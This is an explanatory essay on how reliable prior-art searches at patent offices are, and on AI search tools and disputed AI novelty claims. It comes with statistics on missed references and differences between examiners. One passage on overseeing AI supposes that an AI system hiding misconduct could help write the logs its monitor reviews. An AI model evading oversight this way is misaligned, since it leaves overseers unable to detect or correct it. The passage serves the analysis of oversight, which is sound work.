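# Relying on AI verdicts that people cannot check: lessons from patent prior-art search

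## What a prior-art search decides, and why "nothing found" is hard to check

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for up to 20 years. Only new inventions qualify, so before granting a patent, an examiner at a patent office searches for *prior art*, which is everything made public before the application's relevant date that bears on whether the invention is new or obvious. There are well over a hundred million documents to search. If the search finds an earlier description of the same invention, the examiner can read it and judge. If it doesn't, the examiner has only a *nothing-found verdict*, a report that the search found no prior art that defeats the claim. Nobody can confirm such a report by reading it, and AI now produces more and more of them.

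### Two disputed claims of novelty

The same difficulty arises outside patents. In October 2025 OpenAI's model GPT-5 got credit for solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had only found published solutions. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that lists Erdős's problems and marks each one open or solved. The first post about the model was accurate. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that on October 12 Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI praised the model for literature search and said it had "solved" problem 339 by noticing that someone had solved it 20 years before. Bubeck's colleague Mark Sellke then wrote that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, went further and announced solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Weil deleted his post, but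 Olson (2025) quotes it in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*.

Bloom called this a misrepresentation. "Open" on the site only meant "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", according to his reply in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). So the label was one well-read person's "nothing found" verdict, but Weil's post presented it as a fact about mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems moved from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of them had been solved years earlier. Correcting a label was easy once somebody had found the paper, because a mathematician could read the proof.

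The second episode remains unsettled. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on September 23, credited the discovery to agents running on Claude, the company's AI model. About 950 agents searched DNA data for 21 hours and flagged an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria. The gene sits beside a long array of evenly spaced repeats, a layout that resembles part of the gene-editing system CRISPR. In the accompanying technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the enzymes "a novel family". Objections followed, which Hunt (2026) covered for CNN in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

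The main objector was Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen whose unpublished doctoral work dealt with the same viral signatures. "It is essentially the same finding," Mestre told CNN, as quoted in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Mestre had kept drafts and analyses on a private Claude account but does not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts. The company, which calls the find ART, also said it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

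Mestre and Anthropic could both be right, because Anthropic's statement concerns published work, while Mestre's concerns drafts that, as Recul notes, nobody outside can yet compare with the company's data. Under patent law, a private draft is not prior art, so it would not affect a claim's novelty even if its author saw the repeats first. In most countries a talk open to the public does count as prior art, but it may leave no document for a search to find. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said of the enzymes that "Many of us know about these systems", in a comment that Bot Mutiny takes from the New York Times. Whether such knowledge would defeat a patent claim depends on how it spread, which a database query will not settle.

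### From application to first decision

The US Patent and Trademark Office received about 527,000 new applications in fiscal year 2024 and had 8,944 examiners, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The two main parts of an application are the specification, which describes the invention and how to make and use it, and the *claims*, which are numbered sentences that define what the patent would cover. Examiners judge novelty claim by claim, so one claim can fail while another in the same application survives.

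Contractors first classify the application by technology, which routes it to an examiner who knows the field. The examiner then searches US and foreign patents, scientific journals and other material, within a fixed allowance of hours. The invention also has to be a kind of thing that patents may cover, and the application has to describe it clearly, but those questions turn mostly on the application itself. Two requirements depend on the search:

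- **Novelty.** A claim fails if a single earlier document describes everything in it.
- **Nonobviousness**, which European law calls inventive step. A claim can be new and still fail, if the difference between it and the prior art would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Here the examiner may combine several documents.

A document that an examiner cites against a claim is a *reference*. The examiner reports the result of the search in a first office action, a letter that explains which claims fail and why. The applicant can argue or amend the claims, and the examiner then reviews the application again and issues a final decision. After that, the applicant can seek further rounds of examination, appeal to a board inside the office, and go to the federal courts. US law entitles the applicant to a patent unless the office can show a reason to refuse one, so a search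 that finds nothing makes a grant more likely.

An invented example shows how little it takes to defeat a claim. Suppose an application for a garden tool begins like this:

> 1. A watering can comprising a container, a spout, and a float inside the container, the float being visible through a transparent strip in the container's wall.
>
> 2. The watering can of claim 1, in which the spout folds flat against the container.

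The examiner breaks claim 1 into its parts and looks for one document that describes them all. A seed merchant's catalogue from the 1930s lists a "sprinkling pot" with a pouring tube and "a cork bob behind a mica pane, to show what remains". The pot is a container, the tube is a spout, the bob is a float and the pane is a transparent strip, so claim 1 is not new, even though the applicant never saw the catalogue and the merchant never sold a pot. If the catalogue had left out the pane, claim 1 would still be new, because novelty fails only when one document describes every part.

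Claim 2 survives this test because the merchant's tube doesn't fold. But if an old patent on an oil can has a spout that folds to save shelf space, the examiner can argue that putting such a spout on the merchant's pot would have been obvious, and the applicant can argue that it wouldn't have been. Applicants often respond to a rejection by adding parts to a claim. Each added part narrows what the patent will cover, and the earlier document must then contain that part too.

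### Why searches miss things

The words "watering can", "float" and "transparent" never appear in the catalogue, so a search for them would miss it. Real patents are even harder to search. *Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models* (Chikkamath, Andersson and Endres, 2026) gives the example of a "wireless power transfer system", which earlier documents may call "inductive charging", "contactless energy transmission" or "resonant coupling". A long specification may introduce "a heat-resistant composite material" once and then write only "the material", so the passage an examiner needs lacks the terms that would help find it. One word can also have unrelated meanings. For example, a crown may be a dental prosthesis, a gear component or a bottle cap. Some of the variation in wording is deliberate, since inventors may choose unusual terms to make an invention look further from the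 prior art than it is.

Other databases have similar gaps. Discussing AI agents in biology, Anthropic lists "missing relevant records because of inconsistent metadata fields" as one way such work goes wrong. Yoon and colleagues observe that the usual genome-mining pipelines look for predefined features and miss anything else.

Even a perfect query cannot find some documents, because most patent applications stay secret for about 18 months after filing. In many countries, an earlier application can still count against a later one once the earlier one is published, although prior art must normally already be public.

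### Found and not found

Suppose the search does find the catalogue. The examiner, the applicant and a judge ten years later can all open it, check the date and compare it with the claim part by part. They may disagree over whether a mica pane is a "transparent strip", but they can all see the page they are arguing about. They also don't need to trust the searcher to accept the reference. It doesn't matter whether an expert knew of the catalogue, a novice stumbled on it, or an AI tool with a poor record returned it among forty useless results.

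Now suppose the search misses the catalogue. The "nothing found" verdict covers every document the search did not return, well over a hundred million of them, and it looks the same whether or not the catalogue exists. A log of the queries can help a little by exposing a careless search, such as one that used no synonyms for "float" or covered only patents. A careful log is weaker evidence, because it lists where someone looked and the missing document is somewhere else. An AI tool's fluent explanation of why it considers the claim new is weak evidence too. Trust in the verdict has to rest on outside evidence, mainly how often similar searches have missed documents before.

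Two measures describe how well a search performs. *Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the search finds. *Precision* is the share of the documents it returns that are relevant. If 20 relevant documents exist and a search returns 50, of which 10 are relevant, its recall is 50% and its precision is 20%. Anyone can work out the precision by reading the 50 documents, but working out the recall requires knowing about the 10 relevant documents that the search missed.

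Chikkamath and colleagues point out that recall matters more than precision for novelty. The two do not always improve together. In CLEF-IP, a European series of patent-search evaluations that began in 2009, simple word-matching systems that also used document structure and patent classes reached substantial recall. More elaborate systems often scored higher on measures that reward precision, without necessarily finding more of the relevant documents. A user who sees fewer irrelevant results could easily conclude that the search has become more complete.

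Measuring recall requires *ground truth*, the answers treated as correct when scoring a person or a machine, and in this field those answers themselves come from searching. If testers build the answer key from references that past examiners cited, any document those examiners missed counts as irrelevant, and a tool that finds it loses points. Chikkamath and colleagues found a different problem in a public competition run by the US patent office, which used a model to build the key. The correct answers were the model's nearest neighbours, the patents it placed closest to the one in question. Entrants could reach extremely high scores by exploiting this and other features of the set-up, so those scores are little evidence of an ability to find prior art.

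### What an empty search leaves behind

How worried an examiner should be after finding nothing depends on two numbers. The first, *p*, is the chance, before the search, that defeating prior art exists. A sensible starting point for *p* is the *base rate*, which is how often something is true in the whole group. The second, *r*, is the chance that the search finds defeating prior art if there is any.

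Take 1,000 claims with *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.9, numbers chosen only for illustration. Defeating prior art exists for 800 of the claims. The search finds it for 720 and misses it for 80. The other 200 claims really are new and nonobvious, and the search comes back empty for them too. That makes 280 empty searches, and in 80 of them the prior art is out there. The chance that a nothing-found verdict is wrong is 80/280, or 29%. In general:

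chance that defeating prior art exists after an empty search = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the chance that prior art exists and the search misses it. The denominator adds the chance that none exists, so it covers every way the search can come back empty. The formula assumes that the search never reports a defeating reference where there is none, which is reasonable as long as somebody reads the references. If *r* drops to 0.5, the search misses 400 of the 800 cases where prior art exists, which leaves 600 empty searches and a 67% chance that the verdict is wrong. An empty result then lowers the examiner's estimate of the chance that prior art exists only from 80% to 67%.

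| Chance beforehand (p) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 29% | 4% |

Down a column, the risk that an empty result has missed prior art rises sharply with *p*. For a narrow claim in a quiet field, where *p* might be 0.2, even a mediocre search leaves the risk fairly low. For a broad claim in a crowded field, where *p* might be 0.8, a mediocre search leaves a high risk, and reducing it to 5% takes an *r* of nearly 99%.

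*r* is related to recall but differs from it because finding one defeating document is enough. If three exist and the search has an independent 50% chance of finding each, *r* is 87.5%. If the only one is a seed catalogue, *r* is the chance of finding that catalogue. A high average recall can therefore greatly overstate *r* for unusual claims whose prior art is in unusual places.

A second search helps to the extent that it misses different documents from the first. With *p* = 0.8 and two independent searches at *r* = 0.5, the second empty result lowers the risk from 67% to 50%. If the second searcher uses the same words in the same databases and misses the same documents, the risk stays at 67%.

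### Three ways to check the verdicts

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the verdicts prove right. If a tool attaches 90% confidence to its nothing-found verdicts, about 90 in 100 of them should be right. The table shows that a change in *p* can break this match even when the tool searches equally well. A tool with *r* = 0.5 is right in 89% of its empty searches when *p* is 0.2, so a 90% label would be about correct. For claims where *p* is 0.8, the same tool is right in 33% of its empty searches, and the 90% label is far too high.

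A *spot check* estimates the error rate of all verdicts by re-examining a sample of them. It doesn't require confidence figures from the tool, but the estimate is only as accurate as the second search. In the earlier example, 400 of the 600 empty searches are wrong. If the checkers find half of what the first search missed, they will report an error rate of about 33% when the true rate is 67%.

An *appeal* is any procedure in which an affected party can have a verdict examined again. It brings in people who have money at stake and often know things that no examiner does, but they must first know that the verdict affects them. An applicant whose claim fails gets a letter citing the reference and has a reason to appeal. After a mistaken nothing-found verdict, the applicant has no reason to appeal, and the competitor it harms may not hear of the patent until its owner threatens to sue.

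### The same problem in overseeing AI

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods for helping people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided, and much of that supervision also ends in "nothing found" verdicts. For example, a company might have one AI system review a large program for security holes, or read another AI system's logs for signs of misconduct. An engineer can test a reported hole, and someone can read a flagged log entry. But a report that all is well is a claim about every line the reviewer did not flag. The formula applies here too, with *p* as the chance that something is wrong and *r* as the chance that the reviewer would catch it. Estimating *r* may be even harder here than in patent search. Inventors can choose words that hide a resemblance to earlier work, but they cannot rewrite the old catalogue, whereas an AI system concealing its misconduct might help write the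 logs under review. A catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes would then be too high for hidden misconduct, which matters most.

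## The same invention searched by different examiners

A company that wants to patent an invention in Europe, Japan and the United States has to apply in each place, and an examiner in each office then searches for prior art. Researchers can therefore compare several experts' answers to nearly the same question.

### Which documents the offices rely on

European examiners mark each document in a search report with a letter. X means the document defeats a claim on its own, and Y means it does so only in combination with another document. A document marked A is relevant background that doesn't prevent a patent. Documents in Japanese records can be sorted the same way. US examiners don't use the letters, but they have to name the documents they rely on when they reject a claim over prior art, which provides much the same information.

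Wada (2018), in *The Choice of Examiner Patent Citations for Refusals*, used this common ground to compare the three offices. The data cover 43,207 inventions first filed between 2003 and 2010, about half of them from Japan. Wada treated versions of one patent published in different countries as a single document, so a European examiner who cites a German patent and a US examiner who cites its American twin count as agreeing. Examiners cited 408,076 references against these inventions:

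| Offices that cited the reference against a claim | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Japan only | 147,868 | 36.2% |
| US only | 127,556 | 31.3% |
| Europe only | 75,441 | 18.5% |
| Europe and Japan | 19,764 | 4.8% |
| Europe and US | 16,484 | 4.0% |
| Japan and US | 11,035 | 2.7% |
| All three | 9,928 | 2.4% |

About 86% of the references came from only one office. The results hardly change with a looser definition of "the same document" or when the sample is restricted to international applications, for which one office's search report goes to all the others. The share of references common to all three offices stays between 2.4% and 2.6%.

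These figures don't prove that examiners miss nearly everything. Wada kept only inventions for which all three offices had cited something against a claim, and left out applications that an office allowed straight away. So all three examiners found an obstacle every time, but disagreed about which document to use. Under US rules, examiners are supposed to cite "the best references" they have, and one good reference is enough to reject a claim. In the watering-can example, a US examiner might cite the seed catalogue while a Japanese examiner cites an old patent on a water tank with a float and a window, and both rejections could be correct. The comparison also leaves out journal articles and catalogues, because Wada could match only patents across the offices.

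Some of the examiners could see one another's work. They shared the search report on international applications, and US law requires applicants to give the US office any relevant documents they know of, including those a European examiner has found. Wada (2020), in *When do the USPTO examiners cite as the EPO examiners?* (the US and European patent offices), looked at 274,100 US references to see whether this affected what US examiners cited. By the 2018 counts, 16% of US references matched a European one for the same invention. With other factors held constant, a match was 4.6 percentage points more likely once the European search report was out, and 21.9 points more likely if the document appeared in the international search report.

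The larger figure probably overstates the influence of the report. A document that plainly resembles the invention is likely to appear in the international report and in both offices' own searches, even if no examiner copies another. When the European office wrote the international report, a match is almost automatic. The 4.6-point figure is better evidence that US examiners pick up European findings, though it also comes from comparing cases, not from an experiment.

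It's unclear whether sharing improves the combined search. An examiner who receives a colleague's list can search where the colleague didn't, or stop searching. Wada raises both possibilities and leaves the question open. If later examiners mostly stop searching, the offices will agree more but find fewer documents between them.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

The overlap between two searchers' lists can be used to estimate how many documents both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and check what share of the next catch is marked.

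Suppose searcher A finds 4 relevant documents, searcher B finds 5, and 2 documents are on both lists. A found 2 of B's 5 documents, or 40%. If B's documents are a fair sample of everything relevant, then A found about 40% of everything. A's 4 documents are 40% of 10, so the estimated total is 10. In general:

estimated total = (number A found × number B found) / number both found

Here the estimated total is 4 × 5 / 2 = 10. Together the searchers found 7 different documents (4 + 5 − 2), so an estimated 3 remain unfound. The estimate is very unstable with numbers this small. If only 1 document had been on both lists, the estimated total would have been 20, with 12 unfound.

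Across all of Wada's inventions, European examiners cited 121,617 references, US examiners cited 165,003, and 26,412 were common to both. The formula then gives an estimated total of about 760,000 relevant patents. The two offices together cited about 260,000, which would leave roughly two thirds unfound.

Wada's counts can also be used to test the formula, because we know that the Japanese examiners cited 188,595 documents. European examiners cited 29,692 of these, US examiners cited 20,963, and both cited 9,928. The formula therefore gives an estimate of about 63,000 documents for the Japanese set, a third of the true figure. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that one examiner's chance of finding a document doesn't depend on whether another found it. US examiners were much more likely to cite a document if European examiners had cited it, because some documents are easy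 for everyone to find and some inventions are easy for everyone to search.

Shared reports make this worse. Suppose B reads A's list before finishing and adds one document from it to B's own. B now has 6 documents, 3 of them in common with A, and the estimated total drops to 4 × 6 / 3 = 8. The estimate of unfound documents has fallen from 3 to 1, although nobody has found anything new. If B copies A's whole list, the estimate falls to zero. Two AI models trained on much the same data could give similarly false reassurance without seeing each other's answers.

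Differences between claims raise the estimate instead. An applicant may narrow a claim in Europe but not in the US, so the US examiner searches for watering cans with floats while the European examiner searches for watering cans with floats and folding spouts. Their lists then overlap less, and the formula overestimates the number of undiscovered documents.

The lists may also be incomplete, because an examiner who can already reject a claim has little reason to keep searching and may leave out documents that add nothing to the case. Even a perfect estimate from such lists would count the documents that neither examiner *cited*, which may include some that an examiner could have found. If ten documents each defeat a claim and each examiner cites a different one, omitting the other eight does no harm. The reliability of a nothing-found verdict depends on the chance of finding at least one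 such document, the *r* of the earlier formula, and rejection lists provide little information about that chance.

For these reasons, the two-thirds figure shouldn't be taken as a measure of what examiners miss. The method could work if two people searched for prior art against the same claim, without contacting each other, and each listed everything relevant they found. Ordinary examination doesn't reliably meet any of these conditions.

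### Granted in one office, refused in another

The offices also disagree about outcomes, though less than about documents. *Patent Application Outcomes across the Trilateral Patent Offices* (Jensen, Palangkaraya and Webster, 2005) followed about 70,000 inventions from the early 1990s for which the US office had granted a patent. The Japanese office had rejected 14.6% of them and the European office 3.8%. Many of the rest were still pending or had been withdrawn. The claims may also have differed between offices, but the data did not show whether they did.

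When the US grants a patent and Japan refuses one for the same invention, the US examiner may have made a mistake, the Japanese examiner may have made one, or Japan may have a stricter standard. To tell these explanations apart, *Low-quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) fits a statistical model to 408,133 inventions, each with applications in at least two of five offices, the three above plus those of Korea and China.

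The model gives every invention a score for merit, which is the same everywhere, and every office a threshold. Examiners are supposed to grant a patent when the merit exceeds the threshold, but they judge with some random error. In simplified form:

chance that office *j* grants invention *i* = Φ(merit of *i* − threshold of *j* − adjustments)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the difference into a probability. The chance of a grant is 50% if merit equals the threshold, 84% if merit is higher by 1, and 16% if it is lower by 1. The adjustments cover the number of claims, the filing route, whether the applicant is local, and whether the office received the first application.

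The model estimates both merit and thresholds from the pattern of decisions, because neither can be observed directly. An invention that most offices grant gets a high merit score, and an office that often refuses what others grant gets a high threshold. A grant counts as a mistake if the invention's estimated merit falls below the office's own threshold. Leaving the adjustments aside, an invention with a merit of 1.5 is above the US threshold of 0.90 but below the Japanese one of 2.40. A US grant and a Japanese refusal would both be consistent with the offices' own thresholds, while a Japanese grant would be a mistake.

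For each office, the table shows the share of its granted patents that at least one other office refused, and the model's explanation of those refusals. All percentages are shares of the patents that the office granted.

| Office | Threshold | Refused elsewhere | Lower standard here | Mistaken grant here | Mistaken refusal elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0 (fixed) | 26.9% | 16.8% | 0.2% | 9.9% |
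| US | 0.90 | 25.2% | 19.2% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Korea | 1.21 | 25.7% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| Europe | 1.84 | 21.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Japan | 2.40 | 13.9% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

According to the model, most US patents that another office refused were granted because the US standard is lower, and few were granted by mistake. Japan, the strictest office, has the highest rate of mistaken grants. This rate can be high even when examiners are careful, because more inventions fall below a higher threshold and the office has more chances to grant one of them by mistake. China's threshold is so low that hardly any application falls below it, so its office has few chances to make this mistake.

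de Rassenfosse and colleagues conclude that fewer than 10% of any office's patents violate its own standard. This is a useful measure of consistency, but it can't be read as the share of patents that overlook prior art. The threshold absorbs anything that an office does regularly. If the examiners in one office never searched foreign-language documents, they would grant many patents on old inventions, and the model would record a low standard, not a high error rate. And if every office missed the same document, the invention would get a high merit score and no one would be charged with a mistake. de Rassenfosse and colleagues acknowledge this gap themselves. All the examiners may have granted a patent wrongly, they write, and there may be prior art that no examiner will ever find but an opponent in court will.

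The model also needs a clear line between granted and refused applications, which the records often lack. Applicants can withdraw at any time, for reasons that may have nothing to do with prior art. In *Why Patent Applications Fail*, van Pottelsberghe and Petit (2026) tried to find out how often that happens, using 1,530 inventions with applications in Europe, Japan and the US. Ten master's students read the letters from all 4,590 examinations and counted how many objections over novelty or inventive step each office had raised against the main claims.

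van Pottelsberghe and Petit then sorted the 1,568 failed applications by how they ended. If the office's latest letter raised no such objection and the applicant withdrew anyway, they called it an economic withdrawal, on the theory that the applicant had run out of money or lost interest in the market. If the objections were unusually heavy, they counted the failure as a refusal. In between, they looked at who had spoken last. An applicant who answered the letter and then left before the office replied had learned nothing new about the prior art, so this too counted as economic. An applicant who left without answering had probably been put off by the letter.

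By this method, about a third of the failures were economic, with shares of 47% in Europe, 29% in Japan and 21% in the US. Stricter and looser definitions put the overall share between 22% and 43%. Excluding the economic withdrawals removes the impression that the European office is stricter than the US office. The European office granted 62% of the applications in the sample and the US office 71%, but the remaining failures amount to 20% of all applications in Europe, 25% in Japan and 23% in the US.

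Nobody asked the applicants why they gave up, so the classification is an inference. Some who withdrew after a clean letter may have known of prior art that the examiner had missed, but probably not all of these withdrawals were disguised refusals. The economic share was also higher when both other offices had granted the invention (41%) than when both applications there had failed (29%). A failure in one country is therefore weak evidence that examiners elsewhere overlooked something.

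### Examiners in the same office

Comparisons inside one office avoid many of these problems, since the law and the procedure are the same. Cockburn, Kortum and Stern interviewed about 20 current and former US examiners and a similar number of patent attorneys for *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?* (2002). One interviewee said that "there may be as many patent offices as there are patent examiners". Some examiners leafed through drawings, others searched by computer, and some kept private collections of favourite references.

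Cockburn and colleagues then examined 182 patents whose validity the US appeals court for patent cases had ruled on between 1997 and 2000. The court had found just over half invalid. Cockburn and colleagues reconstructed the careers of the 136 senior examiners responsible and found no evidence that an examiner's experience or workload affected the result. Patents fared worse in court if they came from examiners whose patents generally attracted many citations from later ones. They took this as a sign that those examiners were generous in allowing broad patents, which get in the way of more later inventions. But few patents reach an appeals court, and those that do are unusually contested, so these 182 are weak evidence about ordinary examination.

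In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, Lemley and Sampat (2012) followed nearly 10,000 US patent applications from January 2001, instead of starting from lawsuits. The applications went to 2,797 examiners. The technology group that handled an application explained 18% of the variation in how many patents the examiner cited. Adding the examiner's identity raised this to 53%, after correcting for the large number of examiners.

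Experience mattered too, and in a direction that may surprise. Compared with colleagues in their first two years or so, examiners with eight or more years in the office:

- cited 1.7 fewer patents per granted application, against about 6.5 for the newcomers;
- granted 11 percentage points more of their applications, against about 66%;
- were 13 points more likely, when they did grant a patent, to have done so without a single rejection along the way.

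Easier cases don't seem to explain why veterans differ from other examiners. Lemley and Sampat asked roughly two dozen examiners and supervisors how applications were assigned. Most supervisors used the last digit of the application's serial number, which has nothing to do with its merits. Righi and Simcoe, in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, later found that examiners specialize in particular technologies even within the same group, so assignment isn't purely random. But they found no sign that some examiners specialize in more important inventions or broader claims.

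Of the applications also filed in Europe, veterans and newcomers were about equally likely to grant those that the European office had granted, but veterans were more likely to grant those that had failed there. This suggests that veterans let doubtful applications through, and counts against the idea that newcomers refuse good ones. It isn't proof, because some applications probably failed in Europe for economic reasons, and Lemley and Sampat themselves decline to treat European decisions as a gold standard.

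One likely cause is time. The US office gives examiners credit for completed work and expects more of it as they rise through the pay grades. Lemley and Sampat quote figures showing that a junior examiner of data-processing inventions had 45.1 hours to earn two credits, one for a first decision and one for closing a case, while an examiner five grades higher had 31.6 hours. In plastic moulding the allowances were 28.7 and 20.1 hours. The senior examiner had about 30% less time in both fields. But the pattern could also arise if the most thorough examiners tended to leave early for better jobs, and a snapshot of one month's applications cannot rule that out.

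Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, avoided this problem by following the same examiners through a series of promotions, each of which cut their time per application. In data on 1.4 million applications that the office closed between 2002 and 2012, they found that examiners with less time searched less, made fewer rejections for obviousness (which take especially long), and granted more patents. Departures can't explain these changes, because the study compared the same people before and after promotion. But promotion can also change other things, such as giving examiners at a certain grade the right to sign off on applications alone.

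### Examiner decisions as an answer key

The strongest evidence that examiners err comes from inside the US office. Two offices can reach different results because their standards or the claims differ, but two groups of examiners in one office, with similar applications and the same law, should grant patents at about the same rate. If one group's rate is 11 percentage points higher, either that group is granting too many or the other is refusing too many, though the grant rates alone don't show which. Equal rates wouldn't have shown that everyone was right either, since both groups could have missed the same documents.

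This matters for testing search tools because the references that examiners cited are the obvious answer key, and benchmarks for AI agents use them. By Wada's counts, if the European examiners' references were marked against the US ones, their recall would be 16% and their precision 22%. Most of the "wrong" answers would be documents that a trained examiner had read and judged to count against a claim. The same scores for an AI tool would not show whether it was poor or as good as a European examiner. A fairer test would have someone judge the documents that the tool returns against the claim, whether or not an earlier examiner had cited them.

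That remedy isn't available for nothing-found verdicts. The usual substitute is to assume a claim was new if an examiner allowed it without citing anything against it. But how often examiners allow claims this way depends on how long they have worked in the office, and probably on how many hours they had. A tool that learned to predict those decisions perfectly would also reproduce the effects of experience and time limits. Its stated confidence could match the examiners' record exactly and still greatly overstate the chance that no prior art exists.

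## An experiment on who gets good results from a machine-learning search tool

Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners with less time search less and grant more patents, so one obvious remedy is to give them more time. Rai's *Machine Learning at the Patent Office* (2019) reports their later estimate that doubling examiners' hours might cost $660 million a year and would more than pay for itself by reducing rounds of examination and litigation. A search tool that did the same for less money would be better still, but whether a tool can do that depends partly on who uses it. Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal's *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities* (2020) tested this with Sigma, a tool that the US patent office had built itself.

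### The tool and the experiment

Sigma used the patent application itself as the query. It picked out the terms that most set the application apart from other documents, then looked for earlier documents containing those terms. Examiners could give more weight to the title, the abstract, the claims or the specification. Sigma also added synonyms, at first from a general dictionary and later from words that examiners had often used together in past searches. Rai points out that only the later method was a step towards machine learning. Next to each result, Sigma showed signs of relevance, such as whether the document shared a technology class with the application or cited some of the same patents.

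The older method was Boolean search, in which the user types words joined by AND, OR and NOT and gets back every document that matches. A search for "float" misses a document that uses only the word "bob" for the same thing, and the results often include many irrelevant documents.

Choudhury and colleagues asked business school students, some of whom had a background in computer science, to search for prior art. They randomly assigned the students to use either Sigma or Boolean search, and some also got expert help. Random assignment makes the comparison between tools fair, but the comparison between students with and without a computer science background is weaker because those groups may have differed in other ways too.

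Neither tool was better for everyone. Rai describes an early version of the study in which students with a computer science background found prior art more efficiently with Sigma. The others did better with Boolean search, even though it gave them more irrelevant documents. The suggested explanation is that those students were good at discarding irrelevant documents quickly. The published article adds that Sigma favoured prior art whose text resembled the claims, and that finding the most important prior art took expertise in the subject of the invention.

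The experiment doesn't show whether a current tool would beat Boolean search. The participants weren't examiners, and Sigma dates from 2016. Rai found it unclear whether the office ever deployed Sigma, and by November 2018 the office was testing a different product. Today's language models recognise many paraphrases that a dictionary of synonyms would miss, and an AI agent can read its first results and search again in other words. The cause of Sigma's bias is still relevant, though, because it lies in the text the tool starts from, which the applicant writes.

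### One device in two vocabularies

Choudhury and colleagues call the problem "input incompleteness". A tool with excellent training data can still fail if its input leaves out something important, and the person who supplies the input may have left it out on purpose. US applicants don't have to search for prior art themselves, and they can describe the invention in almost any words they like.

Abstract words make an invention look newer than it is, and they also make the patent cover more. Rai quotes computer scientists at the patent office who complained of the "intentional creation" of "abstract vocabulary" in applications. A claim to a "barrier member" covers doors, gates and lids, so more old documents can defeat it than could defeat a claim to a door. But a search for the claim's words will find fewer of those documents.

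Take an invented application for the device that stops a door from slamming. An old patent describes the same thing in a hardware maker's language:

| Part | New application | Old patent |
|---|---|---|
| Whole device | closure assembly | door check |
| Door | pivotable barrier member | door |
| Spring | resilient element | spring |
| Oil | viscous medium | oil |
| What the oil does | attenuates angular velocity | keeps the door from slamming |

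The old patent describes every part of the claim, so the claim isn't new. Suppose a tool like Sigma picks eight terms from the application: closure, pivotable, barrier, resilient, viscous, attenuates, angular and velocity. The old patent uses none of them. A patent on a jar with a "pivotable closure" and a "resilient seal" uses three, so the tool ranks the jar patent above the old door-check patent. A general dictionary might add "elastic" for "resilient" and "thick" for "viscous", but it is unlikely to link "barrier member" to "door".

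Someone who knows door hardware solves this at once, because the trade has long called the device a door check. That person knows which words to try and where such patents are filed, and can see that jar lids are irrelevant. A skilled searcher might notice that the results are all lids, guess that the wording of the claims is skewing the results, and give more weight to the specification, which may say that the barrier member "can be a door". But a skilled searcher who has never heard of a door check may keep refining a query that lacks the crucial term. And a locksmith who types "door AND check" into a Boolean system will get the right patent mixed in with check valves, security checks and many other irrelevant results.

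Wording of this kind also distorts measures of how well a tool works. Suppose half of all claims have prior art that defeats them. The tool finds it 90% of the time when the claim uses ordinary words, but only 30% of the time when the wording is unusual, as it is in a quarter of claims. On average, the tool finds the prior art 75% of the time, and by the formula given earlier, 20% of its nothing-found verdicts are wrong. But the error rate for those verdicts is 9% for ordinary claims and 41% for unusual ones. An examiner who relies on the average will be too suspicious of most applicants and far too trusting of those who wrote their claims to be hard to search.

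Machine learning can close part of the gap. Rai describes a technique called latent semantic analysis, which treats words that often occur together, such as "gene" and "encode", as signs of a shared concept. A developer could also use it to link the words in an application to those in the documents that examiners cited against it. If examiners had often cited documents about door checks against applications for "closure assemblies", the tool would link the two terms.

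But it can learn only from searches that succeeded. Where examiners missed the door checks, the records contain no link between the two vocabularies. Rai therefore wants the training data to include cases in which somebody found further prior art after the grant. That would help with terms applicants have already used to disguise old inventions, but not with a newly invented term until someone connects it to the existing vocabulary.

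### Explanation without full disclosure

If applicants choose words that searches miss, the patent office has to decide how much to tell them about how it searches. In a 2018 request for ideas on AI search, the office required tools to be transparent to the office and to the general public, and said that "Black box solutions will not be accepted." Rai thinks this was too strict.

The argument depends on the difference between explaining a system and publishing it. Publishing a system may explain very little, because the source code shows which learning method the developers used but not the decision rule the system learned from its data, and a full list of a large model's parameters would mean nothing even to an expert. Prior-art search also needs less explanation than many government decisions, because an examiner still makes the decision and the applicant can contest the reference however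 the office found it.

Rai allows one exception. A document counts towards obviousness only if it comes from the same field as the invention or is reasonably pertinent to the problem the inventor was trying to solve. If the software turns up a gun-carriage brake, the applicant may object that no door designer would have looked there, and the office might have to explain why its software treats the two as close. Rai thinks the office could probably do that by describing in general terms how the system learned and what rules it applies, without releasing the code or data.

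One drawback of full disclosure is that private companies may stay away. In 2016 the office hired a firm, AI Patents, to develop a search system. The firm didn't get a follow-up contract, and it said the demand for full transparency was an obstacle.

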